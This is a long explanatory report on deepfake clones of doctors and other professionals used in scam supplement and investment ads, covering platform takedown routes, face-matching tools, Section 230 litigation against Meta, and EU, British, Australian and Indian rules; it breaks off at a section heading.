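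Even an obvious fake profile may stay up. Danielle McMullen, president of the Australian Medical Association, could not get one of herself removed, according to The Medical Republic's *Deepfake doctors put GPs on the frontline*. A doctor wrote on the medical site KevinMD (2025) that scammers on Facebook were selling fake cancer cures in the doctor's name. The doctor asked friends, colleagues and patients to report the scammers at the same time, and sent Meta a legal letter. Facebook suspended the doctor's own account and banned it permanently when the doctor appealed, while the scammers continued to operate.

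Facebook did not explain the ban, but platforms watch for mass reporting because people also use it to silence opponents. A few well-documented reports may therefore be safer than hundreds.

### The fake David Taylor-Robinson

David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, does not use TikTok, but on August 11, 2025, a colleague emailed to ask if he knew he was appearing on it. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) describes how an account called "better_healthy_life" had turned his conference talk on health inequality into a lecture on "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which a hot sleeper sticks one leg out of bed. The clone then recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplement company, and told viewers to follow the link in the account's profile.

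The university reported the videos, and TikTok replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules, but it only restricted their visibility and stopped recommending them. The Health Foundation, a charity, put him in touch with the fact-checkers at Full Fact, whose health work it funds. Full Fact emailed TikTok on September 24, more than six weeks after he had found the fakes, and TikTok then banned the account. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error for the delay.

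The account had posted several videos of Taylor-Robinson and eight of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England. Selbie doesn't use social media and had not seen the videos until Full Fact contacted him. Full Fact also found apparent deepfakes promoting Wellness Nest on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X. Google labelled the YouTube videos as altered or synthetic. Meta said it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts it had flagged. X had not replied when the article came out.

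Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. In an earlier statement, the company said it had never used AI-generated content, and that it asks affiliates to take down posts that break its rules but is too small to monitor them all. It did not answer when Full Fact asked whether the accounts had earned commission. It also did not comment on a blog with instructions for making money from the company with deepfakes, including how to choose people to impersonate and evade platforms' detection.

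Some of the links appeared to contain referral codes. If the codes were genuine, the company or whoever runs its affiliate scheme could look up who gets paid for each one. A professional who finds such a link should save it, because a lawyer could later subpoena the record of who was paid.

### An advertisement with no web address

Anyone who sees a fake advertisement can report it from the menu beside it. The professional may never see it, though, because advertisers choose their audience.

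In early May 2026 a member of the public sent the Auckland ophthalmologist Divya Perumal a link to a fake television interview between clones of her and the journalist Mike McRoberts. Her clone claimed to have created a treatment that restored sight and accused her profession of running a cartel. McRoberts then interviewed Perumal in *Deepfake eye scam a ‘public safety risk’*. She thought the scammers had taken her likeness from her clinic's YouTube channel, which teaches optometrists and colleagues.

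Perumal went to the police, the online safety agency Netsafe and two professional bodies. She also contacted the company hosting the seller's website and reported the site to Google Safe Browsing, which warns people before they open a dangerous page. But she could not report the advertisement to Meta as a scam, because Meta's form required a Facebook web address and the advertisement had none. It seems to have been a *dark ad*, which appears in targeted users' feeds but not on any public page.

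Perumal still had not managed to get the deepfake video removed when *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video* (Jones, 2026) covered the case on June 3. She told Jones that Meta had built its automated tools for copyright complaints and that medical professionals needed their own tool. According to SmarterArticles, she also wrote about the experience in "Medical deepfakes target the vulnerable and degrade trust", published in New Zealand Doctor on July 29.

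Banks did more than Meta to protect Perumal's patients. When an elderly woman with end-stage glaucoma tried to buy the medicine, her bank refused the payment. Banks also blocked other patients' payments, and the sellers then pressed those patients to send their card details. Perumal does not know of anyone who obtained the medicine.

Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements running on its platforms, can sometimes supply the missing address because it gives each advertisement a number and a link. The search mainly covers text, so it can miss an advertisement that names the doctor only in the video. Perumal advises colleagues who see a suspicious advertisement to send the doctor a screenshot immediately.

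Platforms may not respond even to prominent people. The Spinoff reports that Catherine McGrath, chief executive of the bank Westpac New Zealand, repeatedly tried to reach Meta about a deepfake of her promoting an investment scam and never received a response.

### Privacy complaints

People can ask YouTube to remove a realistic AI-made or altered version of their face or voice. The person shown, or a lawyer, must normally file the complaint. YouTube refuses complaints from companies and colleagues, so a hospital's press office cannot file one for a surgeon. The complaint must include the video's address, the times at which she appears, and an explanation of how to recognise her.

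YouTube's reviewers consider whether the video is realistic, whether viewers can tell it is synthetic, whether it is parody or otherwise in the public interest, and whether it shows a public figure endorsing a product. Most of these factors should support removing a fake supplement advertisement. Before reviewing a complaint, YouTube may give the uploader 48 hours to remove the material, according to Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*. YouTube sets no deadline for its own decision.

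### Copyright notices

The owner of the original footage can send the platform a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law on online copyright. The owner must identify the footage and the copy, and sign a statement that the use is unauthorised. The owner does not have to register the copyright first, as they would before suing. A platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from liability for the infringement.

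That threat probably explains why Meta removed the fake Jonathan Shaw within hours of an intellectual property complaint, after ordinary complaints had failed. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who do not exist on X, then reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all of the first group within 25 hours and none of the second group in three weeks. The test compared the two routes directly, but it was small, covered only one platform and used a different kind of fake.

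The professional can use this route only if she owns the footage or can persuade the owner to complain. Taylor-Robinson's clones came from footage of a Public Health England conference and a parliamentary committee. Public Health England closed in 2021, so even finding out whom to ask about the conference footage would have taken time.

If the uploader sends a counter-notice, which a scammer is unlikely to do, the platform must generally restore the video within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

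### The EU's Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of content that is illegal in the EU or one of its member states. The sender must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and include their name, email address and a statement of good faith. The location is usually a web address, but the act also allows other identifying information, such as an advertisement's number in the Ad Library. Perumal could not easily have used the act, because the advertisement seems to have targeted New Zealanders.

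The platform must decide "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but the act sets no deadline in hours or days. If the notice makes the illegality obvious, the platform counts as knowing about the content and can become liable for leaving it up.

If the platform refuses, the professional has six months to complain through its internal system, which may not decide complaints by software alone. She can also complain to the national regulator or go to a certified dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days but cannot bind the platform. These rights are better than anything Perumal had, but a supplement campaign can end long before a dispute body rules.

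A *trusted flagger* can get a faster answer because platforms must give its notices priority. Trusted flaggers are organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise in finding illegal content. An individual doctor cannot become one but can ask one for help. Germany's trusted flaggers include HateAid, which supported Renate Künast, and vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations. A medical association could apply if it could show relevant expertise and independence from the platforms. It would also have to publish a report on its notices at least once a year.

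On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the act by failing to protect users from scam advertisements (Xcelcor, *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?*, 2026). The Commission wants better checks on advertisers and easier reporting (Abdullahi, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

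### India's two-hour deadline

India sets the strictest time limit. Since February 20, 2026, platforms there have had two hours, down from 24, to act on a person's complaint of being impersonated electronically, including with morphed images. Platforms must also obey a removal order from a court or the government within three hours, down from 36.

The two-hour rule does not require fame, so it could help a doctor who would struggle to win a personality rights case in Delhi. Someone else can complain on her behalf. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its protection from liability for what users post. If the platform refuses, she can appeal within 30 days to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often platforms meet the new limit.

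Doctors elsewhere often have no such rule to cite. Canada still has no clear method for getting deepfake videos taken down, according to *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026).

### Meta's face matching

All of these routes require somebody to find the fake first. Likeness matching can do that automatically, and Meta and YouTube both offer it.

Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* explains that the company turns a protected person's profile photos into *embeddings*, numerical descriptions of the face. When Meta's systems flag an advertisement as a suspected scam and it shows a public figure, they compare the face in it with the stored embeddings. Meta removes the advertisement if the faces match and it confirms the scam. Because only flagged advertisements go through this comparison, a fake that looks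 like an ordinary health advertisement may never be checked.

Meta chooses whom to protect. When it expanded the system, it told public figures whose likenesses scammers had already used that it was enrolling them, and let them opt out, according to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024). It asks for consent first where the law requires it. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reports that Meta had enrolled more than 500,000 celebrities and public figures by early 2026. They might include a doctor with a television programme, but Meta does not appear to offer a form that a local surgeon could use to apply.

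The main published result comes from Meta itself, which said that face matching more than doubled the volume of celebrity scam advertisements it detected and removed in testing, according to Briefly's *Meta Expands Use of Facial ID to Combat 'Celeb-Bait' Scams*. Without knowing how many advertisements Meta missed, nobody can tell whether the share it caught rose from, say, 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

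Meta had removed each fake of Martin Wolf, the Financial Times' chief economics commentator, that his newspaper reported, and had recently enrolled him in face matching. A colleague then searched the Ad Library and found more than 1,700 advertisements that used at least three deepfake videos and several doctored pictures of him. They had reached over 970,000 users in the EU alone, as Wolf recounts in The Irish Times' *Playing ‘whack-a-mole’ with Meta over my fraudulent avatars* (2025). Many of the advertisements may have run before he enrolled, so they are better evidence of how well reporting fakes one at a time works than of how well face matching does.

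### YouTube's likeness detection

An ordinary professional can enrol in YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool. In May 2026 the company began opening it to every creator aged 18 or over, and a spokesperson told The Verge that anybody could use it, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*. A surgeon who has never posted a video would still need to open a channel. The tool remains experimental and is not available in every country.

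To enrol, she opens YouTube Studio, the site's dashboard for channel owners, and agrees to the use of her biometric data. She then submits a government ID and a short video of her face. Verification takes up to five days. YouTube makes a template of her face from the video and anything she has uploaded, and compares each new upload with it once. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) explains that YouTube does not search older videos. She should therefore enrol before anyone clones her, and still look for existing fakes herself.

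YouTube then lists possible matches for her to review. She can file a privacy complaint, send a copyright notice or leave the video alone. Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a *likeness claim*, which can block the video completely.

The tool has two important gaps for supplement scams:

- **Genuine footage.** YouTube says that its privacy rules do not cover real, unaltered footage of an enrolled person. If scammers re-edit such footage, as they did with David Amron's, the owner may have to rely on a copyright notice.
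- **Voice.** In September 2026, Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, described voice matching as an extra layer to make face matches more accurate. But Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reported that voice would come later. In December, YouTube began offering a separate tool to detect imitations of singers, as Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced. A doctor whose cloned voice plays over stock pictures should not count on either.

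It is also unclear whether YouTube searches videos uploaded only as advertisements. In February 2025 a reporter found an AI-generated advertisement with Tom Hanks running on the site, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*.

YouTube has published little about its detection tool's results. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that, according to YouTube, creators flagged relatively few videos for removal in the first year or so. That could mean that harmful fakes were rare or that the tool missed them. The early users were also mostly professional video makers, whose experience may differ from doctors'.

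A surgeon can therefore enrol with YouTube in late 2026 but apparently cannot ask Meta to enrol her, even though the fakes of Shaw, Amron and Perumal all ran on Facebook.

### How often do platforms remove fakes?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of reported fakes of professionals the platforms remove, or how long removal usually takes. The removal times for Shaw, Taylor-Robinson and Perumal come from the victims and the journalists they spoke to. Such cases probably overstate the typical delay, because a doctor whose first report gets the fake removed has little reason to contact a journalist.

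The wider evidence is still unfavorable to Meta. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta's safety staff had estimated that in 2023 the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports of scammers who had messaged them. The estimate did not cover advertisements. AI Forensics' *A Pill Hard To Swallow* counted over 46,000 advertisements that Meta had approved since August 2023 for unapproved drugs or with deceptive health claims. Meta had shown them to European users more than 292 million times. Many of the advertisements contained no deepfake, and the count measures what Meta let through, not how it answered complaints.

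### Why fakes come back

The scammer still has the video after a platform removes the post, and an affiliate who loses an account can open or buy another. The 1,700 advertisements with Wolf's likeness show how easily someone can turn a few originals into many slightly different versions. The victim usually has to report each one, except in places with a stay-down duty like Germany's. Some advertisers also use *cloaking*, showing the platform's reviewers a harmless web page and buyers the real one.

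Rinki Murphy, a New Zealand diabetes specialist, saw many versions of herself promoting products for diabetes or weight loss. Health NZ reports that people told her they had stopped their diabetes medication and sent money because they thought she recommended it. Which? found that fraudsters repeatedly posted ads containing medical misinformation on Meta's platforms.

Companies such as BrandShield and Loti AI search for fakes and send complaints for a fee. Loti has advertised a 95% success rate within 17 hours. That would be far quicker than Taylor-Robinson or Perumal managed, but it is the company's own figure and can cover only the fakes it found. A service that searches public posts may also miss dark ads. Before paying, a professional should ask how the service finds advertisements and what share of its removals were advertisements rather than fake profiles.

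### Faster removal and lawful speech

A moderator with two hours to decide may not have time to work out whether a video of a doctor praising a quack cure is a scam, a joke or a news report about a scam. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that India's new deadlines leave little room for human review and encourage platforms to remove too much.

Copyright notices show that wrongful takedowns are a real danger. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and colleagues studied a large sample of notices, most of them about Google's search results, and judged nearly 30% to be of questionable validity. Many of those might have proved justified on closer inspection, but a platform in a hurry would not have checked. Automatic face matching would add false matches to these errors.

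YouTube uploaders can dispute a likeness claim by arguing that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it with AI, or that the person does not appear in it. A claim does not put a strike on the uploader's channel, so one mistake should not lead to the loss of the account. But YouTube has not said how long it will take to review these disputes, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*.

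Fast action is easiest to justify for paid advertisements. If a platform pauses one for a day to ask the doctor shown in it whether she made it, an honest advertiser loses only a day's sales. A delay can do more harm to topical satire. Platforms could therefore act on reported advertisements within hours and take longer over ordinary posts. This would not have caught Taylor-Robinson's clone quickly, because it appeared in ordinary posts. A moderator would have had to watch to the end, or open the account's profile, to discover that the account was selling anything.

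## Can a platform be held liable for the advertisements it runs?

The Los Angeles surgeon may never find out who cloned her likeness, but she knows that Facebook showed the advertisement. Facebook's owner, Meta, is based in California, charged for the advertisement and could pay any likely judgment. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta*, which Jain and Wiley (2026) filed for six consumer and technology groups. An injunction against Meta might also stop copies posted by new accounts, which an order against one seller cannot do.

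No American court is known to have ordered a platform to pay a professional for a fake endorsement. Section 230 is the main reason.

### How Section 230 protects a platform

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Facebook therefore generally cannot be held liable for publishing an advertiser's defamatory advertisement, as a print newspaper can, even if Facebook took money for the advertisement and ignored a warning that it was false.

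Section 230 is a defence, so Meta has to prove that it applies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in a 2024 ruling that, at the start of a case, the plaintiff only has to allege facts that could defeat that defence. The surgeon could argue that her claim concerns intellectual property, which the statute exempts, that Meta helped to create the advertisement, or that Meta broke a promise it had made.

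### Is the right of publicity intellectual property?

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". That phrase includes federal copyright law, but courts disagree about whether it includes state right-of-publicity laws.

In Perfect 10 v. CCBill (2007), a publisher of nude photographs that held the models' publicity rights sued companies that provided payment and other services to websites carrying stolen copies. The Ninth Circuit decided that Congress had exempted only federal intellectual property. It reasoned that state laws on the subject "are by no means uniform", as quoted by Vanderhorst in *Why Is Zuckerberg Using My Image In Dating Apps?*, so an online service would otherwise have to satisfy every state's version.

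Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, persuaded another appeals court to disagree. A convenience store's security camera had photographed her without her permission, and the picture ended up in advertisements for erectile dysfunction drugs and dating sites, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster's Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed*. One of the advertisements, for the dating app FirstMet, ran on Facebook.

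In 2021 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, let her claim against Facebook go ahead by two votes to one. According to FKKS's *Third Circuit Finds No Section 230 Immunity from State Right of Publicity*, the majority reasoned that the exemption does not mention federal law, although Congress specified federal or state law elsewhere in Section 230. The majority also found that state property rights can help markets work, and that Facebook and its supporters had offered no evidence that complying with many state laws would be a burden.

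The Third Circuit's reading fits the text better, while the Ninth Circuit's is easier for a national business to comply with. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement, though the NO FAKES Act would avoid the question for claims under the new right it would create.

For now, the surgeon's rights depend on where she sues. A federal judge in Los Angeles would have to follow CCBill and reject her publicity claim against Meta, unless she had another way around Section 230, while a judge in Philadelphia would follow Hepp. But Hepp covered only Pennsylvania's statute, and in 2023 a federal judge in New York held that Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law protect privacy rather than property. Meta's terms also send users' disputes to California courts, so a Philadelphia doctor with a Facebook account might have to fight to keep the case in Pennsylvania.

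False endorsement claims may not fall within the exemption everywhere, even though they are federal. In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a judge in California, held that the exemption did not cover a claim by a group of impersonated financial professionals, because it involved no established right such as a trademark. He gave the point only a few sentences, and other judges need not follow him. A hospital whose registered logo appeared in the fake advertisement would have a stronger argument.

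### Forrest v. Meta

Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate, has got further than anyone else in pursuing Meta over a stolen likeness. According to his complaint, thousands of Facebook advertisements have used his image since 2019 to sell bogus cryptocurrency investments. He contacted Meta repeatedly, but the advertisements continued. He began a criminal prosecution of the company in Australia, where a private person can do so with prosecutors' consent. Prosecutors declined to take it up in April 2024, ThePrint reports.

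Forrest also sued in northern California. CCBill prevented him from relying on the intellectual property exemption, so he argued that Meta had helped to make the advertisements. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for content provided by others, and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content counts as one of its providers. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content illegal, and displaying the content is not enough.

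Forrest alleged in his complaint that the tools Meta offers advertisers can mix and match an advertisement's pictures, video, text and sound, and use generative AI to favour versions that viewers are more likely to respond to. Meta denied this but could not introduce contrary facts at that stage, according to *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* on Eric Goldman's blog.

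On June 17, 2024, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss Andrew Forrest's case against Meta on Section 230 grounds because the parties disputed what Meta's ad tools had done. According to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Pitts let Forrest pursue his claims for misappropriation of his likeness and for negligence, and dismissed his claims for failure to warn and unjust enrichment but allowed him to rewrite them.

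Forrest then needed Meta's records of how the finished advertisements had looked. In August 2026 Pitts found that Meta had destroyed essential data or let it be erased. Meta said it had needed two years to discover that it had the data, an explanation Pitts called "simply not credible", according to an AFP report in The Standard. He found that Meta had been grossly negligent but had not intended to cause harm.

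Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) reports that, as part of the penalty, jurors will have to treat each missing record as a case in which Meta's tools helped create the advertisement. Meta cannot argue that Forrest needed its data to prove his claims, and it must pay his fees and costs. Its duty to keep the evidence began in 2019, when Forrest's lawyers put it on notice. An impersonated doctor who might sue should therefore write to the platform early and ask it to preserve everything about the advertisement, including the version users saw.

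The case has not reached trial. After the August ruling, AFP expected Meta to ask Pitts to dismiss the case under Section 230 at a hearing by the end of 2026. Even if Meta's tools altered every advertisement, Meta can argue that changing a background or a caption did not make the endorsement false.

### When Meta's AI writes the advertisement

Two decisions by Judge Seeborg on March 24, 2026 show why a platform's advertising tools matter. In Bouck v. Meta, investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing advertisements that appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, the businessman from the television programme Shark Tank, and Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, describes the tool at the centre of the case, Advantage+ Creative, which can generate text and images.

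A Reuters journalist tested Meta's AI by asking for an advertisement about making 10% a week. It produced further sales pitches, including one that promised a steady weekly income from "our proven system", words the journalist had not written. Judge Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if, as the investors alleged, its AI had generated some of the false statements that deceived them.

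He also held that a jury could find that Meta knew about the fraud, because the advertisements had gone through its review and were obviously ridiculous. Meta answered that software did the reviewing, but Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and so could not plead ignorance. Tushnet objects on her blog that this penalises a platform for reviewing advertisements automatically when it could have skipped review altogether. She also asks how investors could reasonably have relied on something so ridiculous. That second objection would not apply to the surgeon's claim, because she does not have to show that anyone was reasonable to believe her clone.

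The investors' success lasted less than three months. The post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog explains that Seeborg dismissed the case in June because a 1998 statute bars such state-law suits over misrepresentations connected with buying securities. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. That statute would not affect a claim about joint capsules.

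In the other case, Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs were the people scammers had impersonated. Advertisements used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment professional, along with invented quotes, to promote shares in Pheton Holdings. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) records that Pheton lost about 90% of its market value within minutes on July 29, 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers had uploaded the false material and Meta's algorithms had amplified it. Judge Seeborg treated amplification as a neutral tool, so Section 230 blocked most of the claims, and the rest failed for other reasons.

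The advisers' new complaint drops their claims about the advertisements and alleges only impersonation in WhatsApp groups, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that Seeborg called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" at a hearing that August.

Bouck may therefore help cheated buyers more than impersonated professionals. Meta's AI may have written some of the false promises that buyers complain about. The surgeon, however, objects to the use of her face, and the judge in Suddeth attributed that choice entirely to the scammers. She would have a much better case if Meta's tools had generated new pictures of her. Forrest's misappropriation claim survived on broader allegations, but the court has yet to test them against the evidence.

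On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made it harder for platforms to escape such cases early. In a suit brought by states and others, it ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, as MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026) reports. A platform that fails to get a case dismissed therefore generally cannot appeal straight away, which gives plaintiffs more bargaining power and a better chance of obtaining internal records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that Meta can afford long lawsuits but smaller services may not.

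### Can a user hold Meta to its own promises?

In 2021 two Facebook users sued Meta over scam advertisements. Christopher Calise had ordered a car engine assembly kit that never arrived, and Anastasia Groschen had ordered a children's activity board and received a small puzzle. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked their claims for negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment, but not for breach of contract. The court reasoned that if Meta promised to act against scam advertisements, its duty came from that promise and not from its role as a publisher.

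The case then depended on whether Meta had made any binding promises. In its 2021 terms, Meta said it would "take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful conduct, and in its rules for users it said it removed content that defrauds people. Courthouse News' *Meta remains on the hook in false advertising suit* (2025) reports that Judge Jeffrey White considered these statements binding promises and let the contract claims proceed. Meta has appealed, arguing that the statements describe only a general monitoring policy. In another filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), it said its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users.

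Seeborg rejected similar contract claims in Bouck and Suddeth. His rulings differ from White's partly because of wording. In Suddeth, Meta's policy was that it "aim[s]" to protect users, which is weaker than saying that it will act. Even if the Ninth Circuit upholds White's ruling, Meta can still soften any remaining promises for future users.

A contract claim against Meta suits a buyer better than a professional whose likeness was cloned. Someone like Duncan Selbie, who doesn't use social media, has no contract with Meta. A surgeon with an account has one, but she would need to show what she lost because Meta broke its promise, and contract damages rarely cover distress.

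### Meta's revenue from scam advertisements

In November 2025 Reuters published internal Meta documents that have shaped most of the suits filed since. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, and had estimated that it showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Reuters reported that Meta blocked an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold.

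The $16 billion includes revenue from illegal casinos and other banned products, not only scams, and Meta did not work out how much of it came from deepfakes. The 15 billion figure is the number of times the advertisements appeared in front of someone, so a single fake might account for millions. The figures therefore don't show how many doctors scammers have cloned, but they suggest that Meta had a financial reason to tolerate doubtful advertisers.

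Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. He also said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months. Meta said it charged suspected scammers higher prices to discourage them. The prices may have done so, but Meta still collected the money from those who paid.

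### Suits by states and consumer groups

On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). Attorney General Peter Neronha alleges that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by profiting from scams while telling users that it kept them safe. One advertisement in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions.

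The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, followed by the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026 and Santa Clara County, California, in May. But MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit against the company over fake property advertisements in June.

The states argue that they are suing over Meta's own statements and conduct. Seeborg rejected a version of that argument from the financial advisers. States have advantages the advisers lacked, including the power to investigate before suing, and they can sue in their own courts, which do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Rhode Island wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the advertisements and a court-appointed monitor. But none of the money would go to an impersonated doctor, though effective monitoring could reduce the number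 of fakes.

### Russmedia and the person in the advertisement

European law has recently given the person shown in an advertisement a more direct claim. In 2018 somebody used Publi24, a Romanian online marketplace run by Russmedia, to advertise a woman as offering sexual services. The advertisement included her photograph and telephone number, and she had not agreed to it. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

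Etteldorf reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, concluded that a host did not have to check advertisements before publication or take measures against copying. The court took a much stricter view on December 2, 2025, holding that the marketplace shared responsibility with the advertiser for the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the EU's protection for hosting services to escape its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

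Those duties begin before publication. The marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. These duties go further than the order that Eckart von Hirschhausen obtained in Frankfurt, which requires Meta to act only after a first report.

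The duty to check identity in advance may not protect an impersonated surgeon, because neither an ordinary picture of her face nor her profession is normally sensitive data. Meta can also argue that a social network differs from a marketplace. But Meta decides who sees each advertisement, so it has more control over the use of her picture than Russmedia had over the use of the woman's. The EU Court's answers to the questions that Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent it in Renate Künast's case should help to settle this. If Meta is responsible, the surgeon could claim compensation from it without having bought anything.

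### Duties to prevent fraudulent advertising

Legislators in the EU, Britain and Australia have also written fraud rules that apply to platforms, mainly for people who lose money.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Does the impersonated professional get a claim? | Does the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in Russmedia | Yes | Probably, although its reach over social networks is unsettled | Not for the purchase price |
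| EU Payment Services Regulation | Not yet applicable | No | Sometimes a refund from the bank, which may then claim from the platform |
| Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 | The act is law, but its duties on fraudulent advertising await a code of practice | No | No |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 | The act is law, but platforms' duties are arriving in stages | Doubtful | Yes, once the duties apply |

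Negotiators agreed the EU payment rules in November 2025, with a transition period of well over a year. Banks that have refunded fraud victims will be able to recover the money from a platform that was told about the fraudulent content and left it up. The main new refund is for customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, so it would rarely cover a person who bought capsules because a fake surgeon endorsed them. Large platforms will also have to check that advertisers of financial services are authorised to sell them, which protects a cloned financial commentator better than a cloned doctor.

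Britain's act will require the largest platforms and search engines to use proportionate systems to prevent fraudulent advertisements and swiftly remove any they know about. Ofcom, the communications regulator, will be able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A doctor can give Ofcom evidence, but the act does not let her sue Meta for breaking this duty.

Australia's framework requires banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, or face penalties of around A$50 million or more. People who lose money will be able to use a dispute service or go to court. The legislators had in mind victims like Janis, the Adelaide woman who bought Glyco Balance. It is much less clear that Jonathan Shaw's institute could recover the A$10,000 of staff time it spent dealing with the fake.

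### Should platforms verify advertisers?

Rhode Island alleges in its complaint that a banned advertiser can return with only a new email address or telephone number. This would be harder if the platform checked an identity document or company registration before taking the advertiser's money. These checks would also help a professional like the surgeon to sue, because the first subpoena might then produce a verified name and address instead of an invented one.

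Meta already verifies some advertisers. In early 2025 it began requiring advertisers of financial products in Australia to say who benefits from and pays for their advertisements. Taiwan requires platforms to check and disclose who is behind advertisements more generally, and in 2025 it fined Meta NT$1 million for incomplete disclosures. In most other countries, supplement sellers face no equivalent check.

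The platforms' main objection to verifying advertisers is cost. Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue from advertisers who remained unverified. Some of those would be honest small businesses put off by the paperwork, but if many were scammers, part of the loss would be money that Meta should not have been earning.

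A more serious objection to advertiser verification is that criminals can hijack an established account, pay someone to pass the check, or register a shell company, as many sellers of fake remedies already do. Advertisers who fail verification in one country may also move to another that doesn't require it. Both problems limit verification, though each extra step costs the scammer money and creates records that investigators can follow.

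Some honest advertisers also have reasons to stay anonymous, such as a group promoting a domestic violence shelter or criticising its own government. A platform could disclose their names only under a court order. It could begin identity checks with advertisements for health products and investments, where impostors do the most damage.

Even if a platform identified every advertiser correctly, a verified supplement company could still run an advertisement featuring the surgeon's clone, because identification establishes who is paying for the advertisement and not whether she agreed to appear in it. For advertisements that show a named professional recommending a treatment, the platform would also need to ask for evidence of consent and check it with the professional or their employer.

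## Can regulators reach the sellers?

The Los Angeles surgeon can also report the capsule seller to a regulator without suing anyone. The fake endorsement deceives buyers as well as wronging her, and the capsules may be illegal no matter who recommends them. A regulator can demand records before it sues, ask a court to freeze a company's money, and sometimes win refunds for buyers. But regulators choose their own cases, and no American or British regulator appears to have completed a case against a seller over a cloned doctor.

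### Deceptive advertising

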